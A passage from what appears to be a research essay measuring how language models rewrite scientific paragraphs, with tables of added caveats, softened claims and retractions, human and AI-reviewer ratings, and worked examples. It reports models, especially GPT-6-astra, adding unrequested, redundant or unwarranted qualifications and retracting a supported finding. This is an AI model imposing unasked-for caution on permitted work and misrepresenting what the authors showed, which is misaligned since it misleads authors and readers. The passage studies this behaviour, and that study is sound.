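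The researchers counted a qualification as ungrounded if nothing in the material the model had received supported it. They included three kinds of sentence:

- a statement of what the results don't show, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that …"
- a doubt that the material doesn't raise, such as a possible alternative explanation
- a restriction to "the evaluated settings" that doesn't say what the settings are

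They also tracked what happened to the authors' claims. They counted a claim as softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision said it had not been shown or that it held only in a narrower form. The table gives the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, which was 0.04 in the authors' own paragraphs.

| Model | Asked only to polish | Asked to prepare for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
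|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The number of caveats a model added depended mostly on the request. No model added any when asked only to polish, and models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. In a follow-up test, GPT-6-astra added 0.77 caveats per 100 words when asked to prepare for review, 0.61 when asked for scientific accuracy, and 0.39 when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted. The last request is probably the best of the three for authors who use GPT-6-astra, though it made no real difference with GPT-5.5.

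Caveats accumulated when a model reviewed and revised its own text. After one round, three recent GPT versions retracted 11% to 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

GPT-6-astra also added the most caveats to the discussion of results when it wrote from a list of the paper's methods and results instead of revising the original text. The list included every result, even the unfavourable ones, so missing information doesn't explain the caveats.

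### Useful corrections and redundant caveats

A model that sees only one paragraph may still be right to doubt it, so two PhD students checked a sample of 58 claims against the full papers. GPT-6-astra had revised or kept each claim when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. The students agreed that 48 of the claims had changed, and both considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary.

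They agreed that 18 of the changes were outright retractions. Both thought 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary, and none involved a claim that both thought the paper supported. Most of these retractions therefore corrected mistakes by the authors. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the automatic tracker had counted 46 retractions among the same claims.

The students also judged 60 added qualifications, 36 from GPT-6-astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both found 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning correct but telling a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. They agreed that 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. An "ungrounded" qualification can therefore still be justified, since the full paper supported about a quarter of these even though the model had not seen it.

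Reviewers and readers reacted differently. Two AI reviewers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10. Their overall scores were 0.7 to 1.3 points higher for versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns than for versions that were only polished. Another model then deleted only the qualifications from 144 of the revised paragraphs, and the overall score fell by 0.82 points. The drop was larger when more words were deleted. Part of it may be deserved, since some of the deleted caveats were warranted.

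Four senior PhD students read both kinds of revision by GPT-6-astra, but never both versions of the same paragraph. On seven-point scales, they rated the reviewer-oriented versions less easy to read (5.05 compared with 5.75) and more effortful (3.60 compared with 2.55). They also thought the authors seemed less certain (3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the caveats made reading harder but apparently didn't reduce understanding. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and the versions differed in more than their caveats.

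### A named limit and an empty one

One of the 20 papers introduces kNN-RE, a program that works out how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. On a test called Wiki80, it scored higher than one rival, PURE, but lower than another, CP. A cautious-sounding sentence could leave that out:

> In the evaluated settings, kNN-RE outperforms strong baselines.

The opening phrase adds nothing, because every experimental result comes from the settings that the researchers evaluated. It doesn't even make the sentence true, since CP did better in one of those settings. A sentence of about the same strength can give the result:

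> On Wiki80, kNN-RE had an F1 score of 87.35, compared with 86.70 for PURE and 87.50 for CP, which needs a large amount of computation for pre-training.

F1 combines the share of relations a program finds with the share of its answers that are right. The second version names the task, the competing programs and a difference in resource budget. It is also easier to refute, because anyone can run the three programs on Wiki80.

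GPT-6-astra's revision of another paper contains both kinds of limit. The paper introduces ALTI, a method for finding which words in a text influenced a language model's output. The authors had explained one result by saying that the datasets with short inputs were simpler. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparisons did not separate input length from the datasets' other characteristics. Both PhD students found the same objection warranted in another of its revisions. In plainer words, it could read:

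> Shorter inputs may be easier to interpret, but our datasets also differed in other ways, and we did not test length separately.

From this, another researcher can see that the next step is to vary the length within a single dataset. GPT-6-astra added that the results did not establish the quality of ALTI's explanations "more generally". An author could delete that without losing anything, because it would be true of almost any experiment.

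### Saying too little

Understating a result can mislead readers as much as overstating it. In 2021, Samuel Bowman argued that language technology researchers who wanted to counter hype had begun to play down real successes, and that this could leave people unprepared for the technology's effects. Several critics in the earlier cases did something similar when they described a failure of particular models as a failure of "graph neural networks" or "AI weather forecasts".

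In one of its unnecessary changes, GPT-6-astra replaced a finding with a caveat. The original paper's readability scores supported its conclusion that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify their articles more than other summaries do. The revision said instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Someone who read only that sentence would not learn that the paper had measured the degree of simplification.

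METR faced the same problem with its trial. Its staff considered titling the main figure "Developers Overestimate Speedup" (METR, 2025). The evidence that developers overestimated the speedup was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, and staff expected the overestimation to hold in more settings. Many of them also believed that AI was advancing quickly, and they worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were useless.

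The researchers reported the slowdown anyway because they had measured a real effect. If they were overestimating AI, playing down a contrary result would have made that error worse. Instead, they put the context in the figure's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks.

METR learned where to state scope from an earlier paper of its own, which reported a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The paper explained in detail that the tasks were software problems that a computer can score, but many readers still took the trend to cover all tasks. METR wished it had been clearer about this in its blog post, which more people were likely to read.

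### Does careful wording cost acceptance?

Authors might accept all this and still write "outperforms existing tools" because they fear that reviewers will reject anything weaker. The evidence on whether reviewers do so is mixed, and it comes from reviewing rules, scores and citations, not from acceptance decisions.

NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses. Under the guidelines for evaluation and dataset papers, authors should generally be rewarded for being open about limitations. But in its main guidelines, NeurIPS also asks whether a paper handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work", and sets a high bar for negative results. An author who claims a win on three of five datasets, rather than a general one, may do well on support and honesty but badly on improvement over previous work.

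*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that articles with broader conclusions had more citations in the medical journal with the highest citation impact. Broader conclusions may attract citations, but important studies may also inspire broader conclusions.

By contrast, the AI reviewers' scores rose with the number of caveats. If conferences rely more on AI reviewers, adding caveats may improve a paper's chance of acceptance, whether or not the caveats are useful. However, the language models did not revise papers as if caution would help. GPT-6-astra retracted 0.8% of the claims when asked to maximize a paper's chance of acceptance, compared with 9.5% when asked to address a reviewer's concerns.

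Authors may therefore have reason to put a broad claim in the abstract to attract readers and a list of caveats further down to satisfy reviewers. Many of the medical articles follow that pattern. A conference could test whether it leads to better reviews by showing human reviewers the same paper with either the broad claim or a scope statement in the abstract, and comparing their recommendations.
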